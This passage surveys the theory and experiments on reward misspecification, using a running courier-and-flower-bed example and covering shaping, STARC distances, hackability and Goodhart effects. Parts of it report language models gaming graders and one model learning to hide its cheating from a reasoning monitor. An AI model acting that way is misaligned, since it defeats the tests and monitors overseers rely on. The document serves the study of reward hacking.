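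Klassen illustrates the problem with a short line of states and no discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Going forward and back therefore gives 1, and enough repetitions give more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each state nearer the goal, a step back gives −4 and the round trip gives −2, the same as without a bonus.

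For the real bicycle, a natural potential would be minus the distance to the goal. With discounting, the agent would still earn a little shaping reward on each lap, but it would earn no more shaping reward in total by circling forever than by riding to the goal.

All this assumes that the sequence of steps never ends. In practice, training often stops when the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time, and then γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not shrink to 0. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of 0 in the state before them, the shaped reward is 900 for entering the first and 109 for entering the second.

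Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step. This does not work, because the states just before the end can have the same imbalance. Setting the potential to 0 wherever a sequence stops, including when a time limit cuts it off, fixes the problem. The last shaping reward then cancels whatever potential the agent has accumulated.

### Scaling, shifting and redistributing rewards

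Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's expected return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative number would reverse the ranking, and zero would give every policy the same expected return.

Adding the same amount k to the reward at every step is a case of potential shaping, with Φ = −k/(1 − γ) in every state, and it raises every return by k/(1 − γ). A designer might subtract 1 from the reward at each step to make an agent hurry. If this penalty continues forever, even after the courier reaches G, every return falls by 10 and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the penalty stops on delivery, cutting loses 1.9 and walking loses 2.71, so the penalty favours the shorter route.

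One more change is possible when an action has an uncertain result. Successor-state redistribution moves reward among an action's possible next states while keeping its expected value the same:

E[R₁(s, a, s')] = E[R₂(s, a, s')] for every state s and action a

Here E is the average over next states s' drawn from the transition function. Suppose that cutting through the bed damages the flowers with probability 0.2. The intended reward subtracts 5 if the flowers are damaged and nothing otherwise, which averages 1. A perverse reward could subtract nothing for damage and 1.25 if the flowers are left intact, which also averages 1. Under both rewards, cutting through has a value of 8 and walking along the path 8.1, so the path is slightly better.

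The agreement depends on the probability of damage. If heavy rain makes the flowers more fragile and raises the probability to 0.9, cutting is worth 4.5 under the intended reward but 8.88, more than walking, under the perverse one. Redistribution can also assign any number to a step that never happens. A reward of a million for jumping from A to G makes no difference while that step is impossible, but it could change behaviour if someone built a bridge between them.

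### When do two rewards rank all policies alike?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when scaling, redistribution and potential shaping, applied in any order, can turn the first into the second. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

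Each change preserves the order, as shown above. That no other change does so follows from the fact that a policy's return is linear in its occupancy measure, the discounted count of how often it takes each step. Any weighted average of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. Under R₁, every policy therefore ties with some mixture of the best and the worst policy. If R₂ orders all policies alike, the policy must tie with the same mixture under R₂. The two scales can then differ only in their unit and zero point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit:

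J₂(π) = cJ₁(π) + k, with c positive

The remaining difference, R₂ − cR₁, therefore gives every policy the same return. If it were the only reward, no action in any state would be better than another, so its value function V satisfies V(s) = E[R₂ − cR₁ + γV(s')] for every action. Setting Φ = −V, the difference has the same average over next states as γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so it is potential shaping plus redistribution.

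The theorem concerns one transition function and one discount factor. Two rewards can rank policies identically under every transition function and still differ by more than scaling and potential shaping, even though redistribution depends on the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate give an example. Under the first reward, only one action in one state earns anything, and it earns 1 if the agent stays where it is and 0.5 if it moves to a second state. The second reward swaps the two numbers. Whatever the probabilities, the action has a positive average reward under both, so both rank policies by how often they take it.

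### The same best policy is a weaker condition

Two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank the others differently. Walking is the courier's only optimal policy for any flower penalty above 0.9. With the intended penalty of 5, cutting through the flowers is worth 4, and shuttling forever without delivering the parcel is worth 0. With a penalty of 20, cutting is worth −11, so it ranks below shuttling.

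Even a small change in the penalty alters the order of some policies. A courier who always heads for C but turns back from there 87% of the time never touches the flower bed, so this policy is worth 3.57 whatever the penalty. Cutting ranks above it when the penalty is 5, because cutting is then worth 4, but below it when the penalty is 6 and cutting is worth only 3. An order over all policies, including random ones, therefore contains information about how much worse one option is than another.

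Skalse and Abate also characterise the weaker condition. Two rewards have the same optimal policies exactly when there is a function ψ of the state such that, under the second reward,

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that are optimal under the first reward and for no others. The function ψ serves as the new optimal value function. A suboptimal action only has to fall short of it, by any amount, which is why the flower penalty can grow without limit. It is also why watching a perfect courier walk round the bed cannot reveal the size of the penalty, an instance of the ambiguity that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study for several kinds of data.

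The difference matters whenever the agent doesn't follow the best policy, either because training stopped too early or because that policy is no longer available. If repairs close the path from C to D, a courier with a penalty of 5 cuts through the flower bed and delivers the parcel, while one with a penalty of 20 shuttles between A and C.

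## Can a small error in the reward change behaviour greatly?

Scaling or shaping a reward can change every number in it without affecting behaviour, but a tiny change to one number can send the courier down a different route. Small errors in general can change the policy abruptly. Whether the new policy can be much worse by the intended reward depends on what "small" means.

### Why the best action can switch suddenly

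*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how optimal policies depend on the reward. If each entry of the reward changes by at most ε, each optimal action value Q*(s, a) changes by at most ε/(1 − γ).

To see why, let D be the largest change in any action value. By the Bellman equation, the optimal value of an action is the average of the next reward plus γ times the best action value in the next state. The reward changes by at most ε. The best action value in the next state changes by at most D, because the maximum of a list can't move further than the entry that moves most. Therefore

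D ≤ ε + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

A small change in the reward can switch an agent's action, because an agent that always takes the best action does so however small its advantage. For the courier, cutting through the flower bed is worth 9 − c and walking is worth 8.1, so the two tie at c = 0.9. If the author writes a penalty of 0.89 but the true penalty is 0.91, the courier cuts through, because cutting is worth 8.11 under the written reward. It should walk, because cutting is worth only 8.09 under the intended reward. This error of 0.02 leads to the same wrong action as leaving out a penalty of 5 did.

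Xu proves that such a jump in behaviour is possible wherever a finite number of actions tie for best. The proof raises the optimal value of one tied action by a small amount δ, then uses the Bellman equation to find a reward that produces the new values. This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)δ, so an arbitrarily small change can make that action the only best one. Choosing evenly among tied actions does not prevent the jump. If two actions tie, the probability of the favoured one rises from 1/2 to 1.

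A small enough error in the reward does not change the best action in a state unless another action ties with it. Suppose the best action's value exceeds the next best by Δ. The error can lower the first value and raise the second by at most ε/(1 − γ) each, so it can shrink the gap by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The best action therefore stays the same as long as ε is below Δ(1 − γ)/2. With a penalty of 5, the gap at A is 4.1, and the courier keeps walking even if every entry of the reward is wrong by 0.2.

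Hand-written rewards can produce many exact ties. Xu points out that when a language model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a vast number of different ways of reaching the correct answer tie. Exact ties are much less likely when rewards are random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a proof that a reward drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of making two different patterns of visits to states optimal, although it may well make several of them nearly optimal.

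### How much value can a switch cost?

The courier who cuts when the true penalty is 0.91 does the opposite of what the author wanted, but the regret is only 8.1 − 8.09 = 0.01.

A general bound follows from the occupancy counts, which sum to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy. If no entry of the written reward is off by more than ε, the written and intended values of any policy differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). At worst, the written reward undervalues the policy that is truly best by this amount and overvalues the policy that the agent learns by the same amount. The learned policy is at least as good under the written reward, so under the intended reward it can fall short by at most the sum of the two errors:

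regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) applies this bound to policies trained on an approximate reward. It also gives a simpler version of the courier's problem, in which one action earns 1 and the reward for another rises from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The returns change by at most 2ε, but the optimal policy may visit quite different states.

With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.4, forty times the courier's actual regret. The bound is this large because it covers rewards that are wrong at every step, always in the most harmful direction. The courier's reward is wrong only on the step into the flower bed, which it takes at most once, so an error of 0.02 there can cause a regret of at most 0.02.

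The bound weakens quickly as γ approaches 1, because errors far in the future then count almost as much as errors now. For ε = 0.02, it rises from 0.4 at γ = 0.9 to 4 at γ = 0.99 and 40 at γ = 0.999. A delivery is worth less than 10, so a bound of 40 is of no use to the courier's author.

The loss can reach the bound when the error recurs at every step. Suppose an agent chooses between two jobs and then does the chosen one forever. The intended reward is 1.02 a step for the first job and 0.98 for the second, but the written reward is 1 for both, so the agent may pick the second. It then loses 0.04 of intended reward at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses equals the bound. At γ = 0.999 the sum is 40, which is only about 4% of the 1,020 the agent would have received from the first job.

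### When an error only looks small

The bound requires every entry of the reward to be nearly right. In practice, someone who checks a learned reward usually knows only its average error on some set of data. Suppose a company learns a reward from records of couriers in which only one step in a thousand enters the flower bed. If the learned reward is perfect except that it lacks the penalty of 5, its average error is 0.005. But a courier trained on it will cut through the bed every time, with a regret of 4.1.

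Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that this problem is general. For a given data distribution that covers everything the agent can do, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward with that error can lead to a policy with high regret. This happens mainly because training changes which situations the agent encounters. If the learned reward is too high for something rare in the data, the agent learns to do it often. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training also penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy, as is common with language models.

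The courier example shows how small the average error must be to guarantee low regret. If every possible step makes up at least a share δ of the data, an average error of e means that no step's reward is off by more than e/δ. The regret is then at most 2e/(δ(1 − γ)). With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this bound guarantees a regret below 1 only if the average error is below 0.00005, one hundredth of the company's 0.005.

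Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) prove a related bound in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It includes a factor K, which reflects how much more often the optimal policies take a step than that step appears in the data. In this example, K is at least 1,000. Gleave and colleagues recommend data that cover all plausible steps, and one source of such data in their experiments is an agent that acts at random.

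Testing the agent that was trained alongside a learned reward may not reveal errors in the reward. The reward can still fail when researchers reuse it to train a new agent from scratch, because the new agent may explore situations for which the reward model had little data. McKinney, Duan and colleagues study these "relearning failures" in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*.

Omitting a term from the reward can be a large error even when it affects little of the formula. The courier's written reward is wrong on only one kind of step, but its largest error is 5, which makes the bound 100, far more than the courier could lose.

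### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Even the largest error in any entry can be a misleading measure of how much two rewards differ, as with the tiny reward and its negative mentioned earlier. For example, if the courier's intended reward is multiplied by 0.001, the result differs from its negative by at most 0.02 in any entry, the same as in the near-tie example. But the best policy under the first reward is to deliver the parcel by the path, while the best policy under the second is to shuttle between A and C forever. Shuttling has a regret of only 0.0081 under the first reward, which is within the bound but equals all the value there was to gain.

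Skalse and Abate criticise an analysis of IRL by Hong and colleagues for using raw distance to judge whether two rewards are close. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of measures to replace raw distance.

STARC stands for "standardised reward comparison", and a STARC metric removes the irrelevant differences between two rewards before it compares them. It first removes potential shaping and successor-state redistribution, neither of which affects the ranking of policies. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy π and replace each reward with

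E[R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s') − V^π(s)]

where E is the average over next states. This number is called the advantage of the action, meaning how much better it is to take that action once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. The metric then divides all the advantages by their overall size, for example the square root of the sum of their squares, which removes the effect of scale. Finally, it measures the distance between the two standardised rewards.

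For the courier, let π be the policy of walking to G, and suppose again that the courier can turn back at C. Every step along the path has an advantage of 0. Cutting has an advantage of 0.9 − c, and turning back has an advantage of −1.71, as it did when V* served as the potential. Listing these two advantages in that order, the intended reward gives (−4.1, −1.71), which becomes (−0.92, −0.38) after division by its size of 4.44. The reward without a flower penalty gives (0.9, −1.71), which becomes (0.47, −0.88) after the same kind of division. The distance between the standardised pairs is 1.48, on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 2 means opposite rankings.

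| Rewards compared | Largest difference in any entry | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.89 and penalty of 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 × intended reward and its negative | 0.02 | 2 |
| Penalty of 5 and no penalty | 5 | 1.48 |
| Penalty of 5 and penalty of 20 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Intended reward and 1,000 times that reward | 9,990 | 0 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that R₂ ranks at least as high. The loss under R₁, as a share of the difference between R₁'s best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. There is also always some such switch that loses at least another constant times the distance. Worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning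 to Misspecification* (2024) calls STARC distance the "right" way to quantify the difference between reward functions, because any other measure with both guarantees must agree with it up to constant factors.

The worst case here covers all pairs of policies, including bad ones, so penalties of 5 and 20 are 0.30 apart even though the courier should walk under both. Someone who trusted the penalty of 20 would switch from cutting to shuttling and lose 4 under the intended reward, about half of the full range of 8.1. This measure is too strict for someone who cares only about the fully trained courier, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong.

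Dividing by size can also magnify a trivial disagreement. If the courier could not turn back at C, the only choice would be between cutting and walking. Penalties of 0.89 and 0.91 would then give advantages of 0.01 and −0.01. Dividing by size would turn these into 1 and −1, making the distance 2. The regret would still be 0.01, but that is the whole difference in reward between the two options.

Skalse and colleagues tested the metrics on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. A STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, the earlier measure by Gleave and colleagues. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, the estimated distance between a reward and a potential-shaped copy of it was 0.90 when it should have been 0, although the metric still ranked the tested rewards in the expected order.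 An engineer could use such estimates to compare candidate rewards, but not to certify that one is close to the intended reward.

One advantage of EPIC is that it does not depend on how the environment works. A STARC distance applies to one transition function and has to be recalculated if the agent moves to an environment with a different one. But no measure can make the environment irrelevant, because the environment affects how much harm a wrong reward does. Gleave and colleagues note that if the next state were random whatever the agent did, every policy would earn the same return, and even a completely wrong reward would do no harm.

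### Smoothing the policy with randomness

Entropy regularisation removes the jumps in behaviour by rewarding the agent for acting unpredictably. At each step the agent receives a bonus of αH, where H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s) is the entropy of its policy in the current state s. Entropy is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature α sets how heavily entropy counts relative to the original reward. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q includes future entropy bonuses.

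Xu proves that this policy changes smoothly with the reward. If no entry of the reward changes by more than ε, the probability of any action changes by at most

ε/(2α(1 − γ))

In the proof, the action values again change by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the exponential formula turns small changes in value into small changes in probability. The guarantee weakens as α shrinks, and at α = 0 a small error in the reward can again change behaviour abruptly.

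The drawback of this stability is that the agent sometimes takes actions it has calculated to be worse. The table shows the original courier, who makes a choice only at A.

| Temperature α | Chance of cutting, penalty 0.89 | Chance of cutting, penalty 0.91 | Regret with the correct penalty of 5 | Regret with the penalty of 5 left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 4.10 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.00 | 4.10 |
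| 1 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 0.07 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 50.05% | 49.95% | 1.25 | 2.23 |

A temperature of 0.1 smooths the courier's behaviour near the tie while losing almost no reward when the penalty is 5, because it is far smaller than the gap of 4.1 between the routes. For an agent with m actions, the added randomness reduces the total reward by at most α log m/(1 − γ), since the agent won't give up more reward than it gains from the entropy bonus. But the last column shows that randomness is a poor remedy for a missing penalty. It reduces the damage only by making the courier less responsive to the reward, which also makes a courier with the right reward perform worse.

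Developers of language models more often use a related penalty for departing from the model they started with. Xu treats this penalty as a tie-breaker that favours the equally rewarded behaviour closest to the original model's.

### Do jumps explain the failures of language models?

Xu argues that the theory explains a range of problems in language models, from cheating on tests to ignoring instructions. Most of the evidence comes from other researchers' experiments, and much of it concerns incomplete rewards rather than small errors. In one experiment, the rate of attempted cheating rose to nearly 80% when OpenAI's o3-mini models trained on programming tasks with a weak grader that checked only whether the code passed the tests. A stronger grader that penalised tampering prevented this. In another, Fu and colleagues found that training the Qwen2.5-7B model to reason raised its accuracy on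 mathematics problems from 13.6% to 28.4%, but reduced the share of answers that met all of the user's constraints from 16.0% to 10.5%. The reward did not depend on meeting those constraints. Both results fit the simpler explanation that an agent neglects what its reward leaves out, and neither requires a discontinuity.

Two other cases seem closer to the theory. OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without revealing it there. Xu interprets this as a jump from one strategy to another, but concedes that nobody knows how large the change to the reward was. Aggarwal and Welleck asked a model to reason at a set length and penalised it by 0.0003 for each token, or piece of text, it was over or under. The model learned to control the length of its reasoning. The penalty per token is small, but it adds up to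 0.3 for a miss of 1,000 tokens, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer.

Xu also tested this directly, using a 72-billion-parameter model and three reward models, for safety, human values and general quality. A slight modification to the safety reward model led to large changes on several safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. But the comparison is between single trained models, and Xu notes elsewhere that random variation in training can make results differ from run to run. Xu also doesn't say how much the modification changed the rewards. The experiment used the penalty for departing from the original model, so the theorem about jumps at ties does not strictly apply, but the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, which is too small to guarantee much stability.

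Xu acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation. The theorems are sound, but they describe optimal policies, and training a large model produces only an approximately optimal one. A convincing test would measure how much the reward changed and how close the competing behaviours were in value, then repeat the training enough times to distinguish a sudden change in behaviour from random variation.

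The theory is more persuasive about behaviour that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose the courier's path were as short as the route through the flowers, and the author had left out the penalty of 5. Both routes would be worth 9 under the written reward, so a rounding error could determine which one is chosen, but cutting through the flowers would have a regret of 5. Similarly, if a reward depends only on a model's final answer, honest reasoning and an invented justification can earn the same reward. A minor change in training could then switch the model from one to the other.

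## When does optimising a flawed reward damage the intended goal?

Optimising a flawed reward can be harmless, for example if the courier's author sets the flower penalty to 20 instead of 5, or harmful, for example if the author omits the penalty. Theorists have studied when training on the written reward could make behaviour worse under the intended reward, and experimenters have measured how often it does.

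### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy improves the outcome under one and worsens it under the other. With J₁ for value under the written reward and J₂ for value under the intended one, this means that there are two policies π and π' with

J₁(π') > J₁(π) and J₂(π') < J₂(π)

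The courier's rewards with and without the flower penalty are a hackable pair, because switching from walking to cutting raises the written value but lowers the intended one. If a pair is unhackable, raising the written value can never lower the intended value.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot would clean the attic in preference to both other rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't choose at random whether to clean a room, but hackable if it can. For example, cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 by this written reward and 1 to the owner, while cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, is worth 0.5 by both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the written value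 and lowers the intended one.

Skalse and colleagues consider any environment with finitely many states and actions, all within the agent's reach. They prove that if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure. If a policy gives every action nonzero probability in every state, small changes to these probabilities can move its occupancy measure slightly in any direction within the polytope of possible measures. The measures with the same value as this policy under the written reward lie on a flat surface through its occupancy measure, and those with the same value under the intended reward lie on another.

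If these surfaces of equal value differ, they cross at the point and divide its surroundings into four wedges. A small step into one of these wedges raises the written value and lowers the intended value. If the surfaces coincide, both values change only when the policy moves off the shared surface. If they rise in the same direction, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. If they rise in opposite directions, every gain under one reward is a loss under the other. The argument fails only for a reward that gives every policy the same value, because it has no such surface.

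### Smaller sets of policies

Ignoring bad policies does not avoid the problem, even though training is unlikely to end with one. The proof needs only a small region in which policies can vary in every direction. Both the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of policies that almost always take the same action in a given state contain such a region.

A finite set of policies has no such region. Suppose the courier can turn back at C but never acts at random. It has three options: walking, worth 8.1; cutting, worth 9 − c; and shuttling between A and C, worth 0. Any penalty c strictly between 0.9 and 9 puts these in the same order as the intended penalty of 5. At exactly 9, cutting ties with shuttling, so the two rewards are still unhackable although their orders differ. Above 9, shuttling scores higher than cutting under the written reward, and the pair of rewards becomes hackable.

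*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* extends this idea to any finite set of policies. If the intended reward gradually changes into its negative, without ever valuing all policies equally, then at some point two policies that it originally ranked differently must tie for the first time. The reward at that point gives those two policies equal value but does not reverse the intended ranking of any pair.

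*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem by requiring that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on one line. The original courier, who cannot turn back, shows why this is necessary. It has only two routes, so any reward that doesn't value them equally either agrees with the intended order or reverses it. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result that extends to agents with an inaccurate model of their environment, and there it finds no comparable exception for finite sets.

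### A hackable reward may do no harm

The theorem doesn't show that training will find the harmful change, or that the change matters much. Suppose the author writes a penalty of 5.01 when the right one is 5. The pair of rewards is hackable, because a policy of heading for C but often turning back can score slightly higher than cutting under the written reward and slightly lower under the intended one. But switching from cutting to that policy lowers the intended return by less than 0.01, and a fully trained courier would walk to G under either reward and have no regret.

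Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts policies that training is very unlikely to produce. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way, yet a policy that did so would count as one that the written reward wrongly ranks low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not establish whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or detrimental, let alone catastrophic.

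*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a better definition should also exclude written rewards unrelated to the intended one and set a threshold below which the intended value counts as bad. A trusted reference policy can supply the threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of hackability to just two policies, the reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. It proves that its repaired reward can be unhackable for that pair. This guarantee is much weaker, but it covers the comparison a developer usually cares about, which is whether training made things worse.

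### When a reward leaves out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a stronger conclusion for one kind of flaw. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the agent's objective depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum level. The agent keeps changing the world to raise its objective, which either reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

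If this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest level. Otherwise the agent could do better by lowering a missing attribute further to raise one that is included. The loss in total value may still be moderate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best division gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below 0, a system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends with 7.07 for each and 0 for the others, for a total of 14.1.

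The loss is unlimited if two further conditions hold: at least one missing attribute can fall far enough, and any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, when each further increase in an attribute adds less value and takes more resources.

As a simple example, let x be the speed of a courier service and y the state of the gardens on its routes, both measured from today's level. Limited resources mean that x + y ≤ 0, and the total value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y). Today's value of −2 is the best possible. An agent that maximises speed alone lowers y as far as it can and sets x = −y. If y cannot fall below −1, the value drops to −3.1. If y can fall to −5, the value drops to −148, and if y has no lower limit, the value falls without bound.

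Changing the value to 2x + y removes the problem, since every unit moved from gardens to speed then gains 1 overall, however bad the gardens get. The unlimited loss therefore depends on diminishing returns as well as on the omission. It also requires that the value can fall without limit. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, the loss always has a limit, and the original courier cannot lose more than 4.1.

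Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use the model to find remedies. If the agent can hold the attributes missing from its objective at their current levels, raising its score on that objective is safe. If it can't, a person can update the objective regularly, each time including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This works if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Without an assumption about waste, they show that switching the agent off at once gives the best guaranteed result.

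Other recent theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang proved that an agent optimising an evaluation with finitely many dimensions must underinvest in any aspect of quality the evaluation omits. Marklund and colleagues measure how much information the written reward carries about the intended one. In their model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless that amount is extremely large. But they prove that even a little information can help an agent of limited ability improve on the current situation, a result they call Goldilocks' Law.

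### Do stronger agents do more damage?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in four simulated environments, where agents controlled some of the cars on a highway, set social distancing rules during a COVID-19 outbreak, played the Atari game Riverraid, or gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents by a separate reward representing the intended goal. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

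| Environment | Flaw in the written reward | Intended reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too low | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too low | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Sudden fall |
| COVID-19 | Penalty for harm to health too low | No fall |
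| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No fall |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Fall, but not sudden |

In the clearest case, the reward was average speed. Small networks learned to let cars merge onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to brake. Average speed rose, but the average commute also got longer because the cars on the ramp did not move. Every network could in principle have found this higher-scoring policy, but only those above a certain size did, so testing only smaller networks would have given no warning of the problem.

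Other kinds of ability also lowered the intended reward. More precise control of the cars reduced it, and more testing for infection reduced it slightly in the COVID-19 simulation. When the reward in Riverraid gave smooth movement too little weight, longer training reduced the intended reward, but larger networks did not.

Some of these results depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the intended objective. In the glucose simulation, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, as the written reward specified, but gave more insulin. The researchers count this as harm because they score the treatment by its cost, at $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, but many patients would disagree. The researchers also designed the nine rewards to be flawed, so the results can't show how often ordinary mistakes cause harm.

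Pan and colleagues also found that a written reward could do damage even when it was strongly correlated with the intended one across the agent's experience. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how with an example. A text generator produces one of three answers, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their written rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The correlation between quality and reward is 0.88 because the third answer is rare. Average quality starts at 0.74. If training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, average quality rises to 0.86 at β = 30, falls to 0.55 at β = 200 and approaches 0.4 as β increases further. As quality falls from its peak, the average reward increases only from 0.62 to 0.64.

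Studies of language models give more mixed results on whether more capable models exploit flawed rewards more. In *SpecBench* (2026), more capable coding agents hacked less. Weak and strong models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between the two scores shrank with ability without disappearing. This need not contradict Pan and colleagues. In their traffic simulation, an agent could raise its score further only by blocking the ramp, whereas a better programmer can pass the visible tests by writing software that works.

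The quality of the reward still matters in large models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an "outcome-only" reward still made models with 32 billion parameters worse on average. An "answer-aware" reward improved models of every size on average, but the lowest hacking rate it achieved was 11.9%. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models of up to 14 billion parameters played simple grid games with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Training raised the visible reward, while the hidden measure stalled or fell. Changing the prompts, the model size or the bonus for random behaviour made no fundamental difference.

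*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also provides some support for sudden changes. It reports a threshold in one training environment, where visible hacking appeared only in models that, when the researchers probed them directly, also showed signs of working out what the evaluator would accept.

### Goodhart's law as geometry

The rise and fall in the three-answer example is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Karwowski and colleagues attribute this pattern to the shape of the polytope of occupancy measures. Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the written value fastest. If that direction is less than 90° from the intended reward's, the intended value rises too. Eventually the path meets a face of the polytope, where the probability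 of some action has reached 0 and cannot go lower. The path then has to turn and follow the face, and the new direction may lower the intended value.

The courier who can turn back at C shows both stages. Suppose it starts by choosing at random at A and at C, and the author has left the flower penalty out of the written reward. Its written value is 8.18 and its intended value is 5.05. Following the steepest path mainly makes it turn back less often, which raises both values. By the time it has stopped turning back, it cuts through the flowers 66% of the time, its written value is 8.69 and its intended value is 5.41. After that, it can raise the written value only by cutting through the flowers more often, which brings the written value up to 9 and the intended value down to 4.

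Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the intended value starts to fall. The designer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards, measured after removing differences that don't affect how they rank policies. Training should stop when the written value gained per unit of distance through the polytope drops below sin θ times the steepest possible rate. Beyond that point, the path is more than 90° from at least one reward that the bound allows, so the intended value could be falling.

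For the courier, the rate drops to 49% of its maximum at the turn. The true angle is 76°, so a designer who knew it would set the threshold at 97% and stop at the turn, with an intended value of 5.41. A designer who believed the angle was at most 20° would set the threshold at 34% and continue past the turn, and the intended value would fall to 4. Even with the correct threshold, the intended value is well below the 8.1 for walking, because the rule only limits how far the agent follows the written reward and doesn't add the missing penalty.

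In experiments on small artificial environments, the intended value rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Karwowski and colleagues generated the rewards at random, so this figure does not estimate how often real designers would meet the problem. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It also requires occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large problems. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related worst-case approach by training a policy against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the intended one.

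### Objectives that no reward expresses

All these results assume that an intended reward exists. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some objectives cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

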